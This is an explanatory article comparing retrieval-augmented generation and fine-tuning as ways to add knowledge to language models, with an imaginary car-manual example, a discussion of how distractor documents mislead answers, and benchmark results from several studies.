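# Retrieval versus fine-tuning for adding knowledge to language models, and how models handle irrelevant documents

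## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and anything the model can state from memory comes from them. The model has no information about events after its training ended, or about documents its developers never had, such as a company's internal reports or the owner's manual of a car released last month.

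There are two common ways to add new knowledge to a language model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search program finds text related to the question in a document collection and adds it to the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on the new material.

Does retrieval or fine-tuning add knowledge better, and how do irrelevant documents affect the answer? The second question arises because a search almost always returns some text that does not contain the answer, and models sometimes base their answer on that text anyway.

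One example can illustrate both fine-tuning and retrieval. An imaginary driver asks, "What pressure should the rear tyres have when the car is fully loaded?" The answer, 2.9 bar, is in an imaginary manual that the model has never processed. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure with real BMW manuals in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*.

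### The retrieval route

Before the driver asks anything, a program splits the manual into chunks, passages short enough to search separately and paste into a prompt. Sturm and colleagues used the manuals' own small sections, which gave 2,168 chunks averaging 107 tokens. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025), Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues split the manual of a single SUV into 4,914 paragraphs for BMW's in-car assistant CarExpert. Chunk size matters because a long passage mixes the tyre pressure with many other topics.

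Next, an embedding model, a separate and usually much smaller network, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its training places texts with related meanings close together. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the search program compares the two. A common measure, which *Chronological Knowledge Retrieval* (2026) applies to construction records, is the cosine of the angle between the question vector q and the chunk vector d:

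cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. Some systems skip the division and rank by the dot product q · d. The program then keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, the "top k". Sturm and colleagues kept ten for OpenAI's models and five for Meta's Llama models. Keyword search, an older method, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. Many systems run both vector and keyword search.

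The embedding model processes the question and the chunk separately, so the comparison is between two summaries. A reranker processes them together and scores the pair. This is more accurate but far too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker only reorders the shortlist and often shortens it.

Finally, the program assembles the prompt from an instruction (answer from these passages, and say so if they do not contain the answer), the remaining chunks and the driver's question. Using figures from Sturm and colleagues, a 350-token instruction template, ten chunks and a 19-token question come to about 1,440 tokens. The same question without retrieval takes about 320. If the right chunk is in the prompt, the model only has to copy out "2.9 bar". Its weights do not change, so if the next question arrives without the chunk, the model has no more information about the manual than it had before.

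### The fine-tuning route

Without a search, the figure has to come out of the weights, so training has to put it there. Training works on the next-word loss. For each word of a text, the model assigns probabilities to all the words that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, averaged over the T words of the text:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

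Suppose the manual reads "With five people and luggage, inflate the rear tyres to 2.9 bar", and the model gives "2.9" (counted here as one word) a probability of 0.05. The loss at that word is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the loss at that word is about 0.1. The formula counts every word equally, so "inflate" and "the" matter as much as "2.9", even though the pressure is the important part.

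Fine-tuning on raw text, such as the manual itself, is called continued pretraining. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) call it unsupervised fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* and note that it needs a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) than the original training did. Otherwise the model may lose abilities it had before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

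Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs instead: a question or instruction x, and a wanted answer y. The loss has the same form but typically counts only the words of the answer, −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Ovadia and colleagues doubt that one common version, instruction tuning on general tasks, teaches a model new facts at all; in their account it mostly improves behaviour. Pairs written from the manual are a different matter, because their answers carry the facts. Sturm and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write as many questions and answers as each section would yield, trained on 13,936 of the pairs and tested on 1,417 others. The weak point is coverage. If no training pair mentions the pressure for a full load, the fine-tuned model has no way to learn it, whereas a search could still find the sentence. (A third recipe, context distillation, trains a model without the document to answer as the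 same model does with it.)

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Many projects therefore use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of big matrices that multiply their inputs. LoRA freezes such a matrix W₀ and adds a correction made of two thin ones:

h = W₀x + BAx

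Here x is the input and h is the output. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W₀. The small dimension they share is the rank, r. Training changes only A and B, and B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins.

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than the original weight matrix holds. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains r × (inputs + outputs) = 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 new numbers, or 0.4% as many. At the rank of 64 that Sturm and colleagues chose for the manuals, the share is about 3%. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that a developer must store for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the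 developer can add BA into W₀ once, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

Hu and colleagues also showed that LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on several older models. They tested it on sentence classification, summarisation and turning questions into database queries. Those are skills, so the results don't show that matrices this small can also hold the contents of a manual.

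### Closed-book and open-book testing

A closed-book test gives the model only the question, so the answer must come from the weights. An open-book test also puts documents in the prompt. Ovadia and colleagues compare a model with retrieval to a student who has the textbook only during an exam on an unfamiliar subject, a fine-tuned model to one who studied the textbook beforehand, and the original model to one who lost access to it when the teacher announced the exam. A developer can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model and giving it documents.

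The terms were already in use when Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the retrieval method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and connected a search over them to BART, a text generator with 400 million weights. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, their best version answered 44.5% correctly. T5, a model with 11 billion weights that answered without retrieving documents, scored 34.5%, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

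An open-book score reflects both what the model already knew and what it read in the prompt. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Testing whether a model learned something from a document therefore requires facts it could not have known already. Unpublished vehicle records are good for this, but car manuals are less suitable because customers can obtain them and parts may have been in the original training data, as Sturm and colleagues acknowledge about the manuals they used.

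Lewis and colleagues also showed in 2020 why retrieval is attractive when facts keep changing. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. They changed only the document collection and left the weights alone. Similarly, a carmaker that revises its tyre pressures can replace the chunk that lists them, while a fine-tuned model needs more training.

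The original system was partly a fine-tuning method, since its designers trained the generator together with the question encoder used for search. Most later systems combine an off-the-shelf embedding model and language model without training either.

### Gold documents, distractors and random documents

For any one question, the chunks of the manual fall into kinds that the experiments treat very differently.

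| Kind of document | Example from the imaginary manual | Right response if the model must rely on this passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gold document: contains the answer | "With five people and luggage, inflate the rear tyres to 2.9 bar." | 2.9 bar |
| Distractor: resembles the question in topic or wording, lacks the answer | "With one or two people and no luggage, inflate the rear tyres to 2.4 bar." | Abstain |
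| Random document: drawn without regard to the question | "To pair a phone, switch on Bluetooth and select the car's name." | Abstain |

Distractors and random documents are both irrelevant, meaning that neither contains the answer. Abstention means the model says that it cannot answer or that the passages do not contain the answer. If a driver asks for a tyre pressure that the retrieved manual passages do not give, abstention lets the driver look further, while a wrong answer of "2.4 bar" leaves the tyres too soft.

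Distractors overlap with what search engineers have long called "hard negatives", but the two are not identical. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) point out that a hard negative is an irrelevant passage that the search system ranks highly, whereas a distractor is identified by its effect on the model that writes the answer. One of their examples is a sentence giving Robert Todd Lincoln's birth date, retrieved for a question about when his father, Abraham, was born.

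### Why search brings in distractors

Distractors get into the prompt even when the index is well built, because the search ranks chunks by resemblance to the question, and a passage can resemble a question without answering it. The imaginary manual might contain the sentence "Check the pressure of the rear tyres whenever the car is fully loaded", which repeats the driver's question almost word for word but gives no figure. The gold sentence, which mentions five people and luggage, looks less like the question.

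Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, measured the gap with families of near-identical tables in which only one table could answer each question. In their example, a user asks which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The right table scores 0.88 for similarity, but a table covering the wrong periods scores 0.89 because one of its entries is 14 days. Across 209 questions, the best embedding model ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% and the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. When it found the right family, it picked the right table about 27% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. These families were built to be confusing, and retrieval from a manual may be easier. But on 77 questions about naturally occurring tables, one embedding model reached the right family for 94.8%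 and the right table for 14.3%.

Some of this comes from crude biases in the embedding models. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that several widely used ones favoured short texts, repeated names and exact word matches. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, they ranked a text that repeats the title three times and mentions mixed reviews above one that names the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. When a document without the answer combined several of these features, even the best models ranked the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. Those were older embedding models, but the 2026 table experiments used much newer ones, and larger sizes barely helped.

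A reranker helps find the gold document, but the irrelevant passages it ranks highly can be more distracting. Tian and colleagues used a reranker to judge whether each table could answer the question, which raised the share of questions with the answering table in first place from 18.2% to 57.4%. Amiraz and colleagues gave models one irrelevant passage at a time, told them to abstain if it held no answer, and measured its distracting effect as the probability that a model answered anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down, and after an ordinary reranker was applied, those in the top five were more distracting still. This is probably because a passage that gets past two relevance checks without containing the answer usually looks very much like one that does.

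The number of passages adds to the problem. Each of CarExpert's test questions could be answered from exactly one paragraph, so a top-ten list holds at least nine passages that aren't needed. Retrieving fewer passages risks losing the gold one, which contains the answer. Good ordering doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025), models still failed when all the gold passages came first and distracting ones followed. Developers can also use retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, which trains a model on mixtures of gold documents and distractors.

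### Models that run their own searches

The pipeline described so far searches once, with the user's own words, but by 2026 many systems work differently. *ITER* (2026) recounts how tools such as WebGPT and ReAct let a model search while working on a problem, examine the results and search again. A later system, Search-R1, learned when to search by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of supplying example answers. *GRASP* (2026) describes an agent that can search by meaning, search by keyword or open a full paragraph, so that it brings in long text only when it needs to.

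For the tyre question, such an agent could notice that its passages cover only a lightly loaded car and search again for "luggage". This is an advantage over a single search, but each extra search can add irrelevant text to the prompt. The agent can also search by keyword instead of using embeddings. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), agents running in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and a custom system answered 116 questions about long chat histories, and keyword search gave higher accuracy than embedding search whenever the results went straight into the prompt. Chat logs may suit keyword search unusually well, since people tend to ask about a conversation in the words they used in it. In the car manual, a keyword search for "rear tyres" would return both the 2.4 bar sentence and the 2.9 bar one.

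## Benchmarks that compare retrieval and fine-tuning on the same questions

The most direct way to compare retrieval and fine-tuning is to test the same model on the same questions with each method. A complete comparison tests both the original and the fine-tuned model, each with and without retrieved passages. The original model without passages serves as a baseline, because it may already have some of the answers in its weights or may guess them. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average.

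### Exam facts and recent events

Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft ran all four arms in 2023 on three models with 7 billion weights each: Meta's Llama 2, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Orca 2, which is instruction-tuned. Some questions came from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and covered anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. The models' original training had probably covered much of this material. To test facts it could not have covered, the team cut Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023 into chunks. GPT-4 wrote four questions per chunk and picked the two most specific. After a manual check, the team had 910 questions.

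Fine-tuning here meant continued pretraining on the Wikipedia text for up to five passes. For retrieval, an embedding model found one to five chunks of the same text to add to the prompt. In every condition, the test program appended each answer option to the question in turn and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

On the exam questions, retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 combinations of model, subject and prompt style, often by a few points. On anatomy, Mistral 7B scored 55.6% unaided, 57.0% after training and 68.1% with retrieved text. The gap was far wider on questions about the new events, where the same model went from 48.1% to 50.4% with training and to 87.5% with retrieval. On those questions, training lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%, which is below chance.

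The team then had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each chunk and trained on those. Accuracy rose with every paraphrase they added. With all ten, Mistral 7B reached 58.8% and Llama 2 reached 39.2%. Their explanation is that a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it, so a new fact has to appear in many forms during training. Even so, the best fine-tuned model was almost 29 points behind the same model with retrieval. Mistral 7B with both fine-tuning and retrieval scored 83.0%, less than with retrieval alone.

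Two features of the design favoured retrieval. First, GPT-4 wrote each news question from a chunk that the search could then find, so every question had a passage that answered it. Ovadia and colleagues give this as a reason why retrieval did so well. Second, they found no rule for choosing the number of chunks, and their main results report the best retrieval score from five settings. On chemistry, Mistral 7B scored 47% alone, 49% after fine-tuning, and 45%, 47%, 47%, 50% and 47% with one to five chunks. Retrieval beat fine-tuning there only with four chunks, a setting picked after seeing the scores. This choice can't account for retrieval's 37-point lead on the news questions.

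### Obscure facts

Continued pretraining may have been the wrong kind of training, since the test consisted of questions and the training text contained none. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, trained on question-answer pairs instead. They studied facts that are old but little known, such as the birthplace of someone whose Wikipedia page few people visit. They tested twelve models, with 80 million to 11.3 billion weights, on three sets of such questions (PopQA, WiTQA and EntityQuestions). The language model Zephyr wrote the training pairs from the summary at the top of each relevant Wikipedia page. The team then fine-tuned with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory.

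The main comparison simulated perfect retrieval by always including that same summary in the prompt. On PopQA, Mistral 7B answered 21.5% of questions correctly on its own, 30.7% after fine-tuning and 80.3% with the summary in its prompt. Llama 3, a newer Meta model with 8 billion weights, improved only from 32.5% to 32.8% after fine-tuning, but scored 81.3% with the summary.

Soudani and colleagues also tested real retrievers, which don't always find the right passage. Their best one ranked the right summary first for 59.4% of the PopQA questions. With its top result in the prompt, Mistral 7B scored 60.1%, about 20 points lower than with perfect retrieval but still about twice the fine-tuned score. Giving the model three passages instead of one raised its score to 65.2%, and giving it five brought no further improvement.

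Retrieval helped most on the least popular subjects, which is partly to be expected, since a model is least likely to have memorised facts about them. The search also worked better for obscure subjects than for famous ones, probably because fewer other pages mention them and could rank above the right one.

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval was usually best for models of up to 3 billion weights, but several larger models lost a point or two when fine-tuning was added. StableLM 2, with 1.6 billion weights, rose from 76.1% with the summary alone to 82.1% with fine-tuning as well, the highest PopQA score of all twelve models. The training method mattered even more than model size. When the team adjusted all of StableLM 2's weights on the same question-answer pairs, its closed-book score rose to 25.7%, better than with QLoRA, but its score with the gold passage fell to 32.5%. Training on questions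 and answers without passages had apparently damaged the model's ability to use a passage.

### Commercial fine-tuning services

Those models were all small, and the researchers controlled every step of the training, whereas most companies would have sent their data to a model provider. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the fine-tuning services that providers offered at the time. They fine-tuned three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two Google models (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash), keeping the default settings except for the number of passes over the data. The study didn't test retrieval, so it can't show which method works better. It is useful because it measures how well a model can use a trained fact to answer a question that differs from the training question.

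The new facts came from Associated Press stories of September 2024 and from descriptions of invented people, such as Falekefud Rabajevu, that gave details like weight, height and job. The updated facts were real changes to medical guidelines and made-up new names for functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular Python library. The models were trained on direct questions with short answers, then tested on changed versions that reworded the question, presented a short clinical case, or asked for a line of code using the renamed function.

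Wu and colleagues report an average of 37% on changed questions about new facts and 19% on updated facts, but the results behind those averages vary very widely.

| Test after fine-tuning (% correct) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, exact training question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
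| News, year changed to a future one | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical guidelines, clinical case | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
| Code with the renamed function | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The 37% is the mean of ten scores, from five fine-tuned models on reworded news and reworded questions about people, but none of the five averaged close to it. Without the two Gemini models the mean would be about 60%, and GPT-4o mini alone averaged above 90%.

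The changed-year row gives reason to doubt the high scores. GPT-4o learned that the first-pitch temperature at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but it gave 93 degrees when Wu and colleagues reworded the question. When they kept the original wording and changed the year to one in the future, it answered 103 degrees again, when it should have declined to answer. Even GPT-4o mini, the best of the five models on reworded questions, got 96% of the changed-year questions wrong. The models also did poorly on questions that required them to use a fact. When the models were asked whether an invented person weighed more than 150 pounds, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 45% after training and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 63% to 54%, both close to chance. No model clearly improved on questions that compared two people.

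Google's models failed in a different way. They could not reproduce the answers to the exact questions they had trained on, so their scores don't show whether a learned fact generalises. Wu and colleagues suspect that the service's method was too weak to overcome the models' existing tendency to refuse questions about unknown people. The problem seems to lie more in the settings than in the models themselves. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned the same two Gemini models with LoRA and got high accuracy when they trained on question-answer pairs about a small number of facts and tested with similar questions.

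All of this is now mostly of historical interest. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

### Questions that need several facts

In all the tests described so far, one fact is enough to answer each question. A multi-hop question requires several, such as the date of a storm and the name of the governor at the time. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests three older 7-billion-parameter models on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions of this kind. The questions come from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024, and the models' training data ended before that year.

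Their results look like a reversal, because supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% untrained, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same for the other two models. The figures for continued pretraining and retrieval fit what Ovadia and colleagues had found. The supervised fine-tuning result is surprising, but it doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons.

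Yang and colleagues cut the event descriptions into chunks of 200 tokens and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions from every chunk. The DeepSeek questions became the training set and the GPT-4 questions the test set, so each test question usually had two training questions about the same chunk. With a car manual, for example, DeepSeek might ask what pressure the rear tyres need with five people and luggage, and GPT-4 might ask which load calls for 2.9 bar. A model trained on the first question would already have seen much of the answer to the second.

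This is a legitimate method that a company could use on its own documents, and Sturm and colleagues did much the same with BMW's manuals. But the score applies only to facts that someone wrote a training question about.

The other reason is how the models answered. The supervised model had a classification head, a small extra layer that replaces word prediction with one score z per option. Training lowers the loss

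L = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_c) )

where y is the right option and the sum runs over all the options. The model's answer is the option with the highest score. In the other arms the program looked at the probabilities of the next word and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest one. That requires the model to turn its answer into the right letter, a skill that a model without instruction tuning has picked up only incidentally. The classification head got thousands of examples of exactly this task. The retrieval arm got three examples in the prompt.

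The study's own results suggest that the format mattered. With the same retrieval set-up, plain Llama 2 scored 67.2% and its instruction-tuned version 75.3%, so practice at following instructions alone added eight points. Yang and colleagues also ran every experiment on QASC, an existing set of eight-option science questions, much of which the models' original training may well have covered. Continued pretraining on 17 million science sentences did almost nothing there, raising Mistral 7B from 35.4% to 36.2% on physics, while supervised fine-tuning took it to 80.6%. Such a large gain on material that is probably not new looks more like learning to answer this type of question than like learning physics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their review of earlier work that supervised fine-tuning can mix up these two effects.

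Continued pretraining may also have been at a disadvantage. The study describes splitting the articles into 1,000-token chunks for this method, but its shared training settings cut every sequence off at 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the models never trained on most of the text.

Yang and colleagues' test would have been fairer if they had given the retrieval arm the same head and the same practice, and had kept some events out of the training questions entirely. They also had no arm that combined fine-tuning with retrieval. Each of their "multi-hop" questions came from a single short chunk, so the search could find all the facts it needed in one place, which is easier than collecting them from several documents.

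Three studies tested Mistral 7B on lists of facts, so their results can be compared.

| Study and questions | Alone | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Retrieval | Fine-tuning and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues: events of 2023, four options | 48.1% | 50.4% (58.8% with ten paraphrases) | not tested | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Soudani and colleagues: PopQA, free answers | 21.5% | not tested | 30.7% | 80.3% with ideal search, 60.1% with real search | 78.4% with ideal search, 61.2% with real search |
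| Yang and colleagues: events of 2024, four options | 27.6% | 32.0% | 81.3% | 65.4% | not tested |

### Predicting what an environment does next

Retrieval's usual lead over fine-tuning may be limited to tasks that involve looking up facts. *How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on learning how a system behaves. A world model predicts what an agent will observe after taking a given action, such as what it will see in a text game after opening the fridge. In this study, the agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted the outcome of each, and the agent took the one whose predicted outcome it rated highest.

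Both methods used a record of past play, which listed what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. For fine-tuning, the team trained the language model to predict the next observation from the previous observation and the action. For retrieval, they put the five most similar past episodes, each with an action and its result, into the prompt. They tested both methods with four language models in five environments: two text games (ALFWorld and TextWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop), negotiations (Sotopia) and a word-guessing game with a hidden impostor (Chameleon).

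By the paper's count, fine-tuning led to higher rewards than retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations. Retrieval led to higher rewards in every Chameleon combination. In nine of the 20, at least one method did worse than a simple baseline, such as asking the untrained model to predict the outcome or using no world model.

The reversal is probably due to repetition. The tyre pressure for a full load might appear once in a manual, but every recorded visit to the shop's search page is another example of the same rules. The effect of data size fits this explanation. In two of the environments, retrieval was already near its best with 40 recorded steps. Fine-tuning gained almost nothing from 40 steps, began to work at about 80, and was still improving in the larger sets, which went up to 2,560.

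Retrieval also used a weak search. Ashok and colleagues gave the model each of the 20 most similar records in turn and noted which led to the best prediction. In the two environments they checked, that record was among the search's top five less than 70% of the time. Searching by situation first and then by action nearly doubled the reward in TextWorld, from 6.50 to 12.62. Fine-tuning's 15 wins were against the simpler search, so it might not win some of those comparisons against the better one.

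This study is also valuable because it used larger models. Nearly all the results above come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Soudani and colleagues did include one with 11.3 billion, and its results followed the same pattern. On PopQA, it scored 11.3% unaided, 15.9% after fine-tuning and 75.2% with the ideal passage. Ashok and colleagues used two models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 26 and 31 billion weights. The table gives the rewards with the larger one, as a share of what the agent earned when it could consult the real environment.

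| Environment | No world model | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| TextWorld | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Chameleon | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sotopia | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning is ahead of retrieval in four of the five rows, but never by more than three points. With Llama 3 on WebShop, the gap was 0.49 to 0.24. The choice of method seems to matter less when the model is already good at the task, though this evidence comes from only one family of models. The combined system did better than either method alone with the large model, and it came first in 17 of the 20 combinations overall. It was trained differently from the combined systems in the earlier studies. Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned on bare text and added passages only at test time, whereas Ashok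 and colleagues also put retrieved records into the training prompts, so the model was trained to use them.

### What decides the winner

These benchmarks compare particular combinations of model, training recipe and search program on one set of questions. They can show that a given recipe fails to teach facts that the same model can use when given them in a document. They can't establish the limits of fine-tuning or retrieval, because a different recipe or search program may do better. The results above also depend on choices that have little to do with knowledge.

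The first experiment in *From Style to Facts* produced a result that depends on format. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about the weather and sport of 2024, then asked it exam-style questions about them. It answered 11% correctly. The same sort of training taught the model to write in a chosen tone so reliably that a second model could match ten responses to ten tones with 96.3% accuracy. To explain the difference, they ran nearly 4,000 tests, varying the number of facts, the kind of fact, the format of the training text and the type of question. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt, so the open-book score was 100% by construction and any shortfall came from the training.

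Accuracy was highest when the training text and the test had the same format. Question-answer pairs were among the best training material, and encyclopaedia-style articles were among the worst, even though they contained as much information per fact. Pairs even beat articles when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. This explains much of continued pretraining's poor performance in the other studies, which trained on articles and tested with questions.

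Numbers were also harder to learn than categories. The fine-tuned models nearly always produced a number of the right order of magnitude, but often the wrong one, such as 912 donors where the answer was 578. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the imaginary manual might well answer the driver with a believable 2.6 bar. Accuracy fell steadily as Zhao and colleagues increased the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training data in proportion. A benchmark with 50 news questions, like the one in *FineTuneBench*, is therefore much easier for a fine-tuned model than a whole manual would be. The models were also poor at using trained facts as a step in longer reasoning, even facts they could state when asked directly.

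The format of the answer can change scores by just as much. Two rows in the Mistral table report supervised fine-tuning on machine-written question pairs, with scores of 30.7% and 81.3%. The first model had to produce a name unaided, while the second had to pick one of four options with a head trained for the purpose. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B scored 48.1% on four-option questions about the events of 2023 and 27.6% on those about 2024. Part of that gap surely comes from the questions, but Ovadia and colleagues scored the full text of every option and Yang and colleagues only its letter, and a base model does much better with the full text. For free-form answers, Soudani and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the reference answer, so "Nathanson" failed where the reference was "Jeff Nathanson", while a response that listed several names passed if one of them was correct.

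How much retrieval can help depends on where the questions come from. If a question writer starts from a passage, that passage contains the answer, and a decent search will find it. Exam questions may have no such passage. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a general model and a medically fine-tuned one, each with and without retrieval, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had 4 billion weights, and the search covered textbook-style text. The fine-tuned model did significantly better than the general model with retrieval, and retrieval didn't significantly help either model. These questions typically describe a patient and ask for the next step, and a textbook passage on the disease may be only part of what the model needs.

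Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, collected about 170,000 Chinese and English news articles (341 million tokens), all published after their base model's training data ended. They trained a separate part of the network to memorise the articles, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing out the right passage word for word from memory before answering from it. In effect, the model does its own retrieval, without a search program at question time. In their tests, it matched strong retrieval systems in accuracy and ran 3 to 19 times faster. This differs greatly from the 2023 result, mostly because the training method changed.

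However, the training questions for *RING* came from the same articles as the memorised text, which brings back the overlap problem. An experiment can separate learned facts from rehearsed questions by training on the text of every article, writing practice questions for only half of them, and testing all the arms on the other half with the same scoring. If accuracy holds up on the articles without practice questions, the weights contain the facts in a usable form.

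## Experiments on training new facts into a model's weights

In the benchmarks above, continued pretraining added little knowledge. Training on question-answer pairs added more, but mainly for questions like those in the training set. Several research groups have since studied where in training facts get lost, and some of their training methods work much better.

### Why raw text teaches so little

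A single training pass over the manual's sentence about a fully loaded car makes "2.9" slightly more probable after those exact words. The driver's question is worded differently, and the loss doesn't measure how the model answers questions, so any improvement in its answer is a by-product. The update also has to be small, and training on the thousands of sentences that follow changes the same weights again.

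Repeated training on the same text helps only a little. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 3,449 hard questions from the SimpleQA benchmark about obscure facts, all with answers in Wikipedia. The model had probably processed these facts several times already, since every mainstream model has Wikipedia in its training data, but it answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. After 20,000 further training steps, mostly on the relevant articles, it answered 15.9% correctly. Lin and colleagues attribute the small gain to overfitting to the articles' wording.

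### Rewording, question writing and Active Reading

If the tyre pressure appears in fifty differently worded sentences, the model gets fifty different lead-ups to "2.9", and a driver's question is more likely to resemble one of them. The ten paraphrases per chunk in the Microsoft study worked this way. Question-answer pairs go further because the lead-up is itself a question. Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words each of rewordings and question-answer pairs from the source articles. The rewordings brought the score to 25.7% and the question-answer pairs to 47.9%.

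Active Reading, the paper's own method, replaces the fixed instruction to reword a document or write questions about it with two steps. The model is first prompted to propose ways to study a particular document. These could include a timeline for a history article, or an analogy or a list of links to related concepts for a technical one. The model then carries out each proposal separately, writing a new text each time, and is fine-tuned on all of these texts. The first prompt has a generic version and a version that names the coming test, such as a trivia competition, and includes an instruction to imagine likely questions before choosing strategies.

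The team also used FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

| Training material | SimpleQA questions | FinanceBench, looking up facts | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Source documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Rewordings | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
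| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, generic | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, test named | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Lin and colleagues report these gains as 312% on SimpleQA and 160% on FinanceBench, relative to training on the repeated documents. The percentages are large partly because the starting scores were low. On all of FinanceBench, the best trained model still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong. On SimpleQA, Active Reading matched the same model with the right document in its prompt, but that was a base model without instruction tuning, which is poor at using documents. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 90.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly with the documents.

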